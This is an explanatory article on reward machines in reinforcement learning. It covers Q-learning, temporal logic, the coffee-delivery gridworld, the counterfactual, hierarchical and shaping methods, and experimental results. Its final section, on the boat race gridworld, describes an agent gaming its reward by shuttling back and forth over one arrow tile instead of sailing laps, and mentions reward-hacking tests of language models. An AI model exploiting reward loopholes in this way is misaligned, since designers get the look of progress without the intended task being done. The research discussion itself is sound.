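# Reward machines in reinforcement learning and the coarse-grained variables they read

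## Reward functions, history and the definition of a reward machine

A reward machine is a finite automaton that specifies the reward in a reinforcement learning problem. An agent, such as a robot controller, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Somebody has to write the rule that turns the agent's behaviour into reward, and for a task with several stages that rule needs memory. For example, a delivery should count only if the agent collected the goods first. A reward machine stores this memory in a small set of states connected by arrows. At each step, it reads a few yes-or-no facts about what just happened, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine", follows the matching arrow and outputs a number as the reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition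 in Reinforcement Learning*.

### Markov decision processes and Q-learning

The usual model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set S of environment states, a set A of actions, a distribution p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ, which is at most 1. An environment state s is the full description of the agent's situation at one time step. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the reward depends only on the current transition.

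A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The discounted return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds about 0.35. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return without being given p or r.

Q-learning is a standard algorithm for finding such a policy. The agent keeps a table with one entry q(s, a) for each pair of state and action, which estimates the return from taking a in s and acting optimally from then on. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent corrects the entry:

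q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′ and is 0 if s′ ends the episode. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. Suppose all entries start at 0, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the agent steps into a goal cell that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The entry for that step rises to 0.5. The next time the agent moves into the cell beside the goal, the entry for that move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, so value spreads backwards along the path. The table converges to the optimal values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn from steps that a different policy generated.

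### Why the current transition is not enough

Toro Icarte and colleagues explain reward machines with an office gridworld, a floor plan of square cells where the agent moves in the four compass directions. The agent picks up coffee by entering a coffee cell and delivers it by entering the office. The grid also has a mail room, decorations that break if the agent steps on them, and four cells labeled A to D. Suppose the environment state is the agent's position and the task is to bring coffee to the office.

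Two runs can both end with the same step east from the corridor into the office, even though the agent passed the coffee machine on the way in one and went straight there without coffee in the other. The final transition (s, a, s′) is identical, so any function r(s, a, s′) must give both runs the same reward for it. If that reward is 1, the best policy skips the coffee, since the detour only delays the reward. If it is 0, the agent earns nothing for delivering coffee. Adding a reward at the coffee machine does not help much, because the agent would receive it on every visit and could earn more by stepping in and out of that cell than by delivering coffee. The task needs a non-Markovian reward, one that depends on earlier steps as well as on the current transition.

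The policy needs the memory too. A corridor cell may lie both on the way to the coffee machine and on the way back, so that the right move there is west before the agent has the coffee and east afterwards. No single action for that cell is right on both trips. A Q-learning table with one entry per position and action also lacks this memory. Even if an outside judge rewarded each delivery correctly, the entry for the step into the office would receive 1 on some visits and 0 on others, and its value would hover around an average of the two that is wrong in both situations.

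Coffee delivery is a simple example of a wider limit on Markov reward functions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers three ways of stating a task and proves that, for each, some pairs of environment and task have no Markov reward function that realises the task. The paper also gives efficient procedures that construct a Markov reward function whenever one exists, so a designer can find out whether a given task has one.

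An engineer could add a "has coffee" bit to the environment state by hand, and that works for this one task. A patrol through A, B, C and D would need a different addition, and so would a delivery of coffee and mail. In *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject, Alechina and Logan likewise note that the coffee-and-mail task is difficult to express with a Markovian reward unless one modifies the states of the MDP specially for it. A reward machine adds the memory without changing the environment, because the memory is stored in the machine and each task has its own machine.

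### Events, automata and temporal logic

A reward machine reads events rather than the agent's position. Events, also called propositions, are yes-or-no facts about the latest step. Toro Icarte and colleagues use eight for the office: coffee, mail, office, decoration, A, B, C and D, each true when the agent is on a cell of that kind. The set of events that are true at a step is the label of that step, for example {coffee} on a coffee cell and the empty set ∅ on every bare cell. Eight events allow 2⁸ = 256 labels, but only nine occur if no cell carries two marks. The events are coarse-grained variables because they have few values and each value groups many environment states.

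An episode now yields a sequence of labels, such as ∅, ∅, {coffee}, ∅, {office}. A deterministic finite automaton sorts such sequences into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It has a finite set of states, including a start state and some accepting states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each pair of state and input symbol. The automaton accepts a sequence if it is in an accepting state after the last symbol. For example, an automaton with two states can recognise the sequences of even length if every symbol moves it to the other state and only the start state is accepting.

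A regular language is a set of sequences that some finite automaton accepts. Regular expressions, which are patterns built from succession, choice and repetition, describe exactly the same sets. The successful coffee runs form a regular language. Each run has any number of steps with neither coffee nor a decoration, then a step at the coffee machine, then any number of steps with neither the office nor a decoration, then a step at the office. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it cannot keep an unbounded count, and reward machines have the same limit.

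Many people find it easier to state a task than to draw an automaton for it. LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces, is a language for such statements about finite sequences of labels. In the semantics that De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out, each formula is true or false at each position of the sequence. Besides "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), the language has operators for time:

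- *Always*, written G. The formula G ¬decoration is true if the agent breaks no decoration from the current step to the end.
- *Eventually*, written F. The formula F office is true if the agent is at the office now or at some later step of the sequence.
- *Next*, written X. The formula X coffee is true if there is a next step and the agent is at the coffee machine then. At the last step it is false, because nothing follows.
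- *Until*, written U. The formula (¬office) U coffee is true if the agent gets to the coffee machine at some step and stays out of the office at every step before it.

The whole coffee task becomes G ¬decoration ∧ F (coffee ∧ F office). Formulas can mean something different here than in ordinary temporal logic, which describes infinite sequences. On an infinite sequence, "always eventually office" means that the agent must return to the office infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite sequence, the same formula only requires the agent to be at the office at the last step.

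LTLf is useful for reward machines because every LTLf formula has an equivalent finite automaton. According to Alechina and Logan, the machine may be doubly exponential in the size of the formula in the worst case. Some automata have no equivalent LTLf formula. For example, an automaton needs only two states to check that a sequence has even length, but no LTLf formula can express this property. A designer who draws the machine directly can therefore specify somewhat more than one who writes formulas.

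### The definition

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a simple reward machine over a set of events P as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, where

- U is a finite set of machine states and u₀ is the initial one;
- F is a set of terminal states, separate from U, at which the episode ends (F is empty for a task that never ends);
- δᵤ is the transition function, which takes a machine state and a label and gives the next machine state;
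- δᵣ is the reward function, which takes a machine state and a label and gives a number.

The machine state u summarises the part of the history that matters for reward. A labelling function L(s, a, s′) connects the machine to an environment by mapping each transition to the set of events that are true of it. When the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, the labelling function gives the label σ = L(s, a, s′). The agent then receives the reward δᵣ(u, σ), and the machine moves from u to δᵤ(u, σ). Over an episode, the machine converts a sequence of labels into a sequence of rewards of the same length, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes.

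The labelling function's input differs between papers. In the 2018 version it was only the arrival state s′. The wider form L(s, a, s′) can also register an action, such as pressing a button, that the resulting state would not show.

Reward machines also have a general form, which outputs a reward function instead of a number. In this form, δᵣ(u) is a function of (s, a, s′), and its value is the agent's reward for the step. A designer might use this to penalize a robot for the exact energy each movement uses in one stage of a task and to ignore energy in another. Even with one machine state, the general form can express any Markovian reward function. The simple form is the special case in which the function depends on the transition only through its label, so δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′) = δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)), with the general function on the left and the simple one on the right. Under a simple machine,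 two transitions with the same label in the same machine state always receive the same reward, so any difference that should affect the reward has to appear in the events.

### The coffee machine, step by step

The reward machine for the coffee task has four states. The agent has no coffee in u₀ and has coffee in u₁. The task ends in u₂ if the agent breaks a decoration and in u₃ if it delivers the coffee.

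| Machine state | Events at the step | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | neither coffee nor decoration | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | u₂ | 0 |
| u₁ | neither office nor decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | office, no decoration | u₃ | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | u₂ | 0 |

In the 2018 diagram, u₂ and u₃ are ordinary states, each with a loop that always gives a reward of 0. The later paper makes the end points terminal, so the episode stops there, but the return is the same.

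An agent might reach the coffee machine on its third step and the office on its sixth. Its first two steps cross bare floor, so the label is ∅, the reward machine stays in u₀, and the reward is 0. On the third step the label is {coffee}, the reward machine moves to u₁, and the reward is still 0. Two more steps over bare floor leave it in u₁. On the sixth step the label is {office}, the reward is 1, and the reward machine moves to u₃, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the return from the first step is 0.9⁵, about 0.59. A route two steps longer would return 0.9⁷, about 0.48, so discounting alone makes the agent prefer the shorter route.

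If the agent starts the same way but cuts a corner on the fifth step and lands on a decoration, the machine receives the label {decoration} in state u₁. It moves to u₂ and outputs a reward of 0, and the episode ends with a return of 0. The machine gives no penalty for the damage, so the agent loses only the delivery reward it could still have earned. An agent with no prospect of delivering anything would therefore have no incentive to walk around the decorations. Alechina and Logan's machine for the coffee-and-mail task instead outputs −∞ when a decoration breaks.

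The empty-handed agent from before correctly receives a reward of 0 when it steps into the office. The machine is in u₀, and the step produces the label {office}, which contains neither coffee nor a decoration, so the machine stays in u₀. The same step would have given a reward of 1 if the machine had been in u₁.

### Product states

The pair ⟨s, u⟩ of environment state and machine state is the product state. Relative to s alone the coffee reward is non-Markovian, but relative to ⟨s, u⟩ it is Markovian again, and the reason is short. When the agent takes action a in ⟨s, u⟩, the environment fixes the chance of each s′. The transition (s, a, s′) fixes the label. The label and u together fix both the reward and the next machine state. No earlier step enters at any point. The product states therefore form an MDP of their own, whose transition probabilities, for a machine that has not yet terminated,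 are

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy has the same expected discounted return in this MDP as in the original environment with the reward machine. An ordinary algorithm can therefore learn a policy π(a | s, u) without modification. For Q-learning the table grows from q(s, a) to q(s, u, a), and the corridor cell gets separate entries for the trip out and the trip back. In the coffee task this doubles the table. (Faster methods, which exploit the structure of the machine, build on the same product.)

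The argument assumes that the environment's dynamics are Markovian. If a full cup slowed the agent down, the probability of reaching s′ would depend on whether the agent had fetched coffee, and position alone would no longer be enough to define the environment state. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) addresses the reverse of the problem that reward machines address: the dynamics depend on history, but the reward is Markovian. Its automaton therefore governs the effects of actions and does not change the reward.

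### Origins

The idea of restoring the Markov property with extra memory long predates reward machines. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove considered an agent that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody had requested it, perhaps within the last k steps. They wrote such rewards as formulas in a temporal logic of the past, because they held that a reward should depend on what has happened and not on what will happen. Their algorithm attached to each state a formula recording the relevant history, and found these formulas by working backwards from what must hold now to what must have held one step earlier.

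In one of their examples, the agent is rewarded when Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. Tracking the necessary history expands the four basic states, one for each combination of P and Q, to twelve. Storing complete trajectories instead would make the number of states grow exponentially with the length of the run. Some tasks still need many states, such as a reward for "P was true n steps ago", which requires 2ⁿ distinct summaries of the history because the agent has to remember whether P was true at each of the last n steps.

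The attached formulas serve the same purpose as the states of a reward machine, but Bacchus and colleagues were writing about planning, where the transition probabilities are known and the problem is to compute a good policy from them. By 2018 several groups had applied temporal logic to learning agents, generating reward functions from formulas. At that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed that the designer write the automaton itself and show it to the learner. They argued that an agent may have to discover how its environment works, but someone has to program the reward, so there is little reason to hide the program's structure from the agent.

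The longer paper by Toro Icarte and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2022, tidied the definition and added further learning methods. The definition has changed little since. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same one, with rewards that depend on the old and new machine states, for agents that see only images. They also note that wider use of reward machines is limited because an engineer typically has to build the labelling function by hand for each new environment, often using internal state that may be unavailable when the agent has only images.

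## The coffee delivery task and learning with a visible reward machine

In most reinforcement learning problems, the agent receives rewards as numbers and has to find out by trial and error when they come. An agent with a copy of the reward machine can instead look up the reward and next machine state after any step, for its current machine state and every other one. It still has to learn how to get around, because the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) are unknown. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe four ways to do this in their 2022 paper. The simplest is Q-learning on product states. The other three use the machine to reuse experience, split the task into parts, or add intermediate rewards.

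### Q-learning on product states

The baseline is ordinary Q-learning with the table q(s, u, a). At each step the agent moves only the entry for its current machine state towards the target r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′). It usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it takes a random action.

This works, but slowly. Suppose the agent wanders into the office fifty times without coffee. Each visit updates an entry for u₀, "no coffee", but none for u₁, "has coffee", so the agent can't use what it learned about reaching the office once it has coffee. To get its first reward, it has to stumble on the coffee machine and then the office, and miss every decoration on the way. Even then, only the entry for the final step rises above 0.

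### Counterfactual experiences

Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) fixes this. When the agent takes action a in s and arrives in s′, it computes the label σ = L(s, a, s′) once. Then it goes through every non-terminal machine state ū, looks up the reward δᵣ(ū, σ) and the next machine state δᵤ(ū, σ), and updates q(s, ū, a) as if it had been in ū. One of these updates uses the agent's actual machine state, and the others are counterfactual experiences, which pair the real environment transition with a different machine state. CRM adds two lines of code to the baseline.

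Suppose the agent steps east into the office without coffee, with all values at 0, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The label is {office}.

| Machine state | Reward | Next machine state | Target | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no coffee (actual) | 0 | u₀ | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u₁, has coffee (counterfactual) | 1 | u₃, terminal | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The agent gets no reward for this step, and the episode continues. But the next time it walks towards the office from one cell further back, still without coffee, the "has coffee" entry for that step rises to 0.225 as value spreads backwards. With enough aimless walking, the agent learns a route to the office for u₁ before it has ever had coffee. Once it finds the coffee machine, it can go straight to the office. Experience with coffee also improves the values for u₀. When an agent that already has coffee passes the coffee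 machine again, it updates the u₀ entry for the step into that cell, with 0.9 × max q(s′, u₁, a′) as the target.

Counterfactual experiences involve no guesswork about what would have happened. Q-learning needs next states drawn with the right probabilities. In the product MDP, the probability of reaching s′ from s by action a is p(s′ | s, a) in every machine state, because the machine state does not affect the environment. The corridors are the same whether or not the agent has coffee. The observed s′ is therefore a valid sample for both u₀ and u₁, and the reward and next machine state can be looked up in the reward machine. An agent with coffee might have chosen a different action, but Q-learning is off-policy, so it can still learn from the action taken.

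CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy in the limit, as long as the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove this by taking Watkins and Dayan's 1992 proof for ordinary Q-learning and adding only the observation that every experience CRM produces still follows the correct transition probabilities. The baseline has the same guarantee, so the case for CRM being faster rests on experiments rather than on the theorem.

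The argument fails if the machine state contains information about the environment that s leaves out. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, give an example in which an agent collects boxes from a grid. Once the agent has picked up box 1, the box's cell is empty, and later visits no longer make the event "box 1" true. A counterfactual update for the machine state "no box collected yet" would record that walking to the cell achieves nothing, which is false for an agent that has collected no box. In such tasks, CRM can update only the machine states reachable after the pickup. The coffee task does not have this problem because the coffee machine never runs out.

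*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* handles a related case, where the automaton state determines which of two sets of dynamics applies. A transition observed under one set is not a valid sample for the other, so the method limits its counterfactual updates to automaton states that share the current dynamics.

CRM has a predecessor, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), from the 2018 paper. QRM keeps a separate value function q_u for each machine state and uses every transition to update all of them:

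q_u(s, a) ← q_u(s, a) + α [ δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′) + γ max q_u′(s′, a′) − q_u(s, a) ], with u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′))

The two methods are identical when they use tables, since a table over (s, u, a) is a stack of tables over (s, a), one for each machine state u. When neural networks replace the tables, QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an extra input. CRM is much easier to implement, because the programmer only has to add the extra experiences to the replay buffer, the store of past steps from which such networks learn.

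### One option per arrow

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) divides the task into options, which are policies with their own starting and stopping conditions. It creates one option for each pair of machine states that an arrow connects. The option from u₀ to u₁ can start whenever the machine is in u₀, and it stops when the machine leaves u₀ or the episode ends. It learns from the machine's reward plus a bonus for causing the intended transition, and the designer can add a penalty for causing a different one. A high-level policy chooses the next option each time one stops, and it learns from the machine's reward alone. HRM uses every environment step to update all the options, by the same counterfactual lookup as in CRM.

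For the coffee machine this gives six options, of which two are loops and two break a decoration. Toro Icarte and colleagues leave out both kinds in their experiments, so only "fetch coffee" and "go to the office" would remain, and the high-level policy would have no choice to make. When the task is to deliver both coffee and mail, it does have a choice, and can learn to fetch whichever is closer first.

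Each option earns its bonus at the next subgoal, before the task ends, which makes HRM learn quickly at first but also makes it short-sighted. Suppose the grid has two coffee machines, one 3 steps from the agent and 9 steps from the office, and the other 5 steps from the agent and 3 steps from the office. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 1, the first machine has a value of 0.9² = 0.81 under the "fetch coffee" option and the second has a value of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, so the agent goes to the first. The whole route then takes 12 steps and returns 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31, whereas the route through the second machine takes 8 steps and would return 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

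More training does not help HRM, because the high-level policy can only choose whether to fetch coffee. The choice between the two coffee machines is made inside the option, whose training ignores what happens after it reaches the coffee. CRM avoids the mistake because its target for the step onto a coffee cell includes the value of being there with coffee, which is higher near the office. A designer could fix HRM by giving each coffee machine its own event and reward machine state, so that the high-level policy could choose between two options, but this would make the reward machine larger. The single event "coffee" is enough to specify the reward but too coarse for HRM to learn the better choice here.

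*Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) shows that, under standard assumptions, an agent that maximises average reward by Q-learning over a reward machine's options finds the best policy among those that choose between the given options. Whether that policy is the best overall depends on the options.

### Reward shaping from the machine

The fourth method changes the reward and keeps the learning algorithm the same. In potential-based reward shaping, the designer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal. Discounted back to the start, the extra reward at step t is γᵗ⁺¹Φ(next state) − γᵗΦ(current state), and its first term cancels with the second term at the following step. If the episode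 ends in a state with potential 0, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(start state), which does not depend on the policy.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials from the machine, without experience of the environment. They treat the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent may pick any label at each step. The value v(u) is the best discounted return from u in this problem. In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, v(u₁) = 1, because the label {office} earns the reward immediately, and v(u₀) = 0.9, because the label {coffee} has to come first. The potential is Φ = −v, so it is −0.9 in u₀, −1 in u₁ and 0 in the terminal states.

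| Step | Original reward | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| bare floor, no coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| picks up coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| bare floor, has coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| delivers coffee | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 |
| breaks decoration, no coffee | 0 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| breaks decoration, has coffee | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |

The agent gets slightly more reward for walking around with coffee than without it, as intended. The last two rows are odd, since the agent now earns 0.9 or 1 for breaking a decoration. Toro Icarte and colleagues point this out and explain that good and bad endings cannot have different potentials, because the theorem requires all terminal states to have the same one. Without the minus sign in Φ (that is, with Φ = v), breaking a decoration would bring a penalty of 0.9 or 1, but delivering the coffee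 would bring a net reward of 0 and each step over bare floor a small penalty.

None of this changes the optimal policy. An agent that breaks a decoration collects a discounted total of exactly 0.9, whether it does so at once or wanders about first. The run from the previous section, which delivers coffee on the sixth step, now returns 0.59 + 0.9 = 1.49.

The initial values affect how the agent behaves before it reaches the optimum. If all values start at 0, breaking a decoration once raises the value of that step to 0.45, while a step over bare floor raises its value only to 0.045, so a greedy agent is drawn to the decorations for a while. If all values start at 2, as in the gridworld experiments of 2022, breaking a decoration lowers the value to 1.45, while a step over bare floor lowers it only to 1.945, so the agent soon avoids the decorations. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based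 Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper, makes the general point that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial values and the size of the external rewards. It derives a constant shift of the potential that improves the guidance without changing the initial values.

### The experiments of 2022

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared the methods in four environments. The baseline always had access to the machine state, so any difference comes from how a method uses the rest of the machine. They measured average reward per step, mostly scaled so that the best policy (or, in the water world, the best run) scores 1. On this scale, a policy that takes 104 steps when the best takes 100 scores 0.96. Under a discounted measure with γ = 0.9, it would score 0.66, so a small gap in their plots may correspond to a larger loss in discounted return.

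In the office gridworld, the agent alternated between four tasks: coffee, mail, a patrol through A, B, C and D, and coffee together with mail. In all four, it had to avoid breaking decorations. Over 60 independent runs, CRM quickly learned to solve all the tasks optimally and far outperformed the baseline. HRM improved faster than CRM at first but settled on worse policies, as expected from the two-coffee-machine example. Shaping helped the baseline and CRM but hurt HRM, and the paper gives no firm explanation. In 60 further runs on the coffee-and-mail task alone, CRM still outperformed the baseline, but by a smaller margin. A single task has fewer machine states that can share the experience from each step.

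The second environment was a Minecraft-like grid in which the agent gathers raw materials and makes things from them. One of its ten tasks was to build a bridge by collecting iron and wood in either order and then using a factory. The team ran 6 trials on each of 10 random maps. The methods ranked the same as in the office, but the gaps between them were much wider because rewards were sparser and plain Q-learning hardly ever found one.

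In the water world, coloured balls bounce around a box and the agent has to touch them in a given order. Positions and velocities are continuous, so a table can't store the Q-values, and all methods used Double DQN, a version of Q-learning with neural networks. CRM again did best over 10 maps with 2 trials each. Shaping lowered the performance of every method in the multitask setting. QRM and CRM performed about equally, but CRM needed a network with 3 layers of 1,024 units to match QRM's separate networks with 6 layers of 64 units.

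The baseline trained on 32 stored experiences per step, while CRM trained on 32 for each machine state. Some of CRM's advantage might therefore come from its larger batches, and the experiments do not separate the effect of batch size from that of the method itself.

The last environment was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. The agent sets the force on each joint, so actions are continuous too, and the methods used DDPG, an off-policy algorithm that handles continuous actions. In the first task, the robot had 1,000 steps to run laps between points A and B and earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap. Averaged over 20 runs, CRM completed about 9 laps by the end of training and HRM about 6. The HRM robot ran at full speed until it reached each point and then overshot, because its option ended there and it got no reward for being able to turn. The CRM robot learned to brake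 before reaching the point. After 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computation, plain DDPG's policy was still no better than random.

The team designed the second task to favour HRM. The robot had to run past points B, C, D and E to reach F, and only F gave the reward of 1,000. HRM reached F in fewer than 90 steps. CRM reached it in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. CRM's counterfactual experiences can contain a reward only if the real transition would have earned one in some machine state. In the first task, a robot that strays back to A while heading for B still generates useful experience for the state in which A is the target. In the second, no machine state gives a reward until the robot is at F. HRM gives a bonus at every point on the way, and in this task running as fast as possible to the next point is close to the best plan for the whole course.

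CRM makes one update per machine state at every step and HRM one per option, so both need more computation. The average running times were:

| Environment | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 s | 11.9 s | 16.1 s |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 s | 32.1 s | 38.6 s |
| Minecraft-like, one task | 0.9 min | 6.3 min | 8.8 min |
| Minecraft-like, ten tasks | 1.3 min | 49.2 min | 62.4 min |
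| Water world, one task | 3.1 h | 3.4 h | 3.8 h |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 h | 23.4 h | 37.1 h |
| HalfCheetah, first task | 7.7 h | 6.4 h | 5.2 h |
| HalfCheetah, second task | 7.1 h | 7.4 h | 5.7 h |

The extra computation is greatest with many tasks, because each step then produces experiences for the machine states of all of them. It is worthwhile for a physical robot, where a step takes far longer than an update. In a fast simulator, the baseline can take many more steps in the same time, so the advantage of CRM is smaller than it looks in plots of performance per step.

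### Later evidence on sample efficiency, exploration and memory

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* provides the cleanest later test of counterfactual updates, comparing the same agents with and without them over 50 training runs each. In a traffic-light task, the updates raised the average return over the first 100,000 steps by 16.2 points, out of a maximum of 100, for an agent that knew the automaton from the start. In a medical gridworld, the gain was only 3.4 points. Part of the difference arises because each traffic step updated 5.7 automaton states on average, compared with 2.3 for each medical step. The updates also raised final returns by 2.3 points in both tasks, so the benefit lasted to the end of training.

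*About Time* (2025) adds clocks to reward machines to handle tasks with deadlines and minimum delays. It generates counterfactual experiences by varying the clock readings instead of the machine states, which gave higher returns and shorter episodes in a taxi task and an icy gridworld. *Do It for HER* (2026) combines CRM with hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the agent ended up. This is meant to address CRM's weakness on the second HalfCheetah task, because relabelling can create rewards where no machine state would have given one.

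The number of machine states is a harder problem. Levina and colleagues note that a task whose N parts can be done in any order needs 2ᴺ machine states, one for each set of finished parts. Delivering coffee and mail needs four, but ten deliveries would need 1,024, and CRM would make up to 1,024 updates per step. Their alternative, the coupled reward machine, has a separate state for each remaining part, and the agent occupies all of these at once. The agent learns one policy per part and chooses the next part that gives the fewest expected steps to the end of the whole task. In their two-box example, it starts with box 2 because that order reaches the goal in 10 steps, while starting with box 1 takes 12. Because this choice accounts for the rest of the task, the method is still guaranteed to find an optimal solution in tabular problems, unlike HRM. In experiments across four domains, it scaled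 better than the baseline algorithms.

Shaping has worked less well. *RECREG* (2026) tested the automated shaping method on agents that learn under safety constraints in a gridworld. One learning algorithm became somewhat unstable and settled on a suboptimal policy. Another collapsed to the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward. Both did better with a different shaping scheme based on cycles in the automaton. These results are consistent with the 1999 theorem, which guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policy but not that a learner will reach it.

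None of the four methods directs the agent's exploration. CRM learns more from each step, but the agent still explores ε-greedily. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) analyses algorithms that use the machine's structure to direct exploration. It bounds their regret, which is the reward they lose over time compared with the best policy. Apart from a common factor, the bound adds separate terms for the number of environment states and the number of machine states. A learner that treats all product states as unrelated has to learn about each one separately, and their number is the product of the two.

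Exploration also interacts with memory when the agent cannot see the full environment state. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) combines each of six neural architectures, one of them without memory, with two exploration bonuses that reward novelty within an episode. The study does not include CRM or HRM, but it uses reward machines to describe which memory a reward supports. In one task, the agent has to find an invisible path by trial and error, and each false step sends it back to the start. Without a bonus, the architectures with memory succeeded in 14 to 20% of evaluation episodes. With one of the bonuses, the best of them reached 63%, a standard recurrent network (LSTM) reached 17%, and the network without memory fell from 6% to 0.

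In this task the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so a reward machine with a single non-terminal state describes the reward. But the agent must remember the path to reach the goal reliably. In the coffee task, the agent can choose its next move from its position and the machine state alone, whereas here the machine state contains no information about the path, so the agent has to store it elsewhere.

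Malegaonkar and colleagues also added a penalty of 1/128 for each false step. The best policy stayed the same, because it makes no false steps, but every architecture stopped exploring and its success rate fell to 0. Adding either bonus brought the two strongest architectures back to between 55 and 59%, even though one bonus was less than a third the size of the penalty.

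## The boat race and writing a task as a reward machine

The boat race is a small gridworld in which a reward for partial progress can lead an agent to make no progress. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) modelled it on a loophole in the video game CoastRunners. A boat sails on a ring of eight cells around a wall. The corners are bare, and each of the four cells between them has an arrow that points clockwise. The boat starts in the top left corner. Each step gives a reward of −1, and entering an arrow tile in the direction of its arrow adds 3. The designers want the boat to complete laps as fast as possible, so they also keep a score, hidden from the agent, of clockwise movement minus counter-clockwise movement over an episode of 100 steps.

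Moving right from the start takes the boat onto the first arrow and earns 3 − 1 = 2. The next move, to the corner, earns −1, and the move after that earns 2 again. But the boat can also back up to the start for −1 and re-enter the same arrow for 2. Either way, its rewards alternate between 2 and −1 and add up to 50 over the episode, even though the boat completes about twelve laps by going around the track and none by going back and forth. Because the rewards match at every step, the two strategies have equal returns under any discount factor.

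According to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), an agent trained on this reward alone finds the loophole without help. The well-behaved boat policies in that paper were trained on a different reward, which is positive for each clockwise move and negative for each counter-clockwise one. That reward depends only on the current transition, so the boat race, unlike coffee delivery, can be fixed without memory. Researchers now also give the task to language models. It is one of the tests in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), and in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) the model is given a text description of the board and told to get the highest reward over 20 steps.

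Leike and colleagues point out that the original reward is not potential-based. With a potential-based reward and no discounting, the boat would lose on the way back exactly what it gained on the way in, but it would also gain nothing from a full lap, which ends in the cell where it started. Potential-based shaping alone therefore can't make the boat sail laps, so some other part of the reward has to encourage them.

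### A machine for one lap

*Reward Machines and Norms* (Alechina and Logan, 2025) gives a reward machine that rewards the lap directly. The machine has one event for each arrow tile: right, down, left and up.

| Machine state | Correct arrow | Next machine state | Reward | Any other arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | right | q₁ | 0 | sink, −1 |
| q₁ | down | q₂ | 0 | sink, −1 |
| q₂ | left | q₃ | 0 | sink, −1 |
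| q₃ | up | q₄ | 1 | sink, −1 |

The boat cannot earn anything more once the machine is in q₄ or the sink. If bare corners leave the machine state unchanged and give a reward of 0, the two boats from above now fare differently:

| Step | Original reward, both boats | Lap: machine state, reward | Back and forth: machine state, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | q₁, 0 | q₁, 0 |
| 2 | −1 | q₁, 0 | q₁, 0 |
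| 3 | 2 | q₂, 0 | sink, −1 |
| 4 | −1 | q₂, 0 | sink, 0 |
| 5 | 2 | q₃, 0 | sink, 0 |
| 6 | −1 | q₃, 0 | sink, 0 |
| 7 | 2 | q₄, 1 | sink, 0 |

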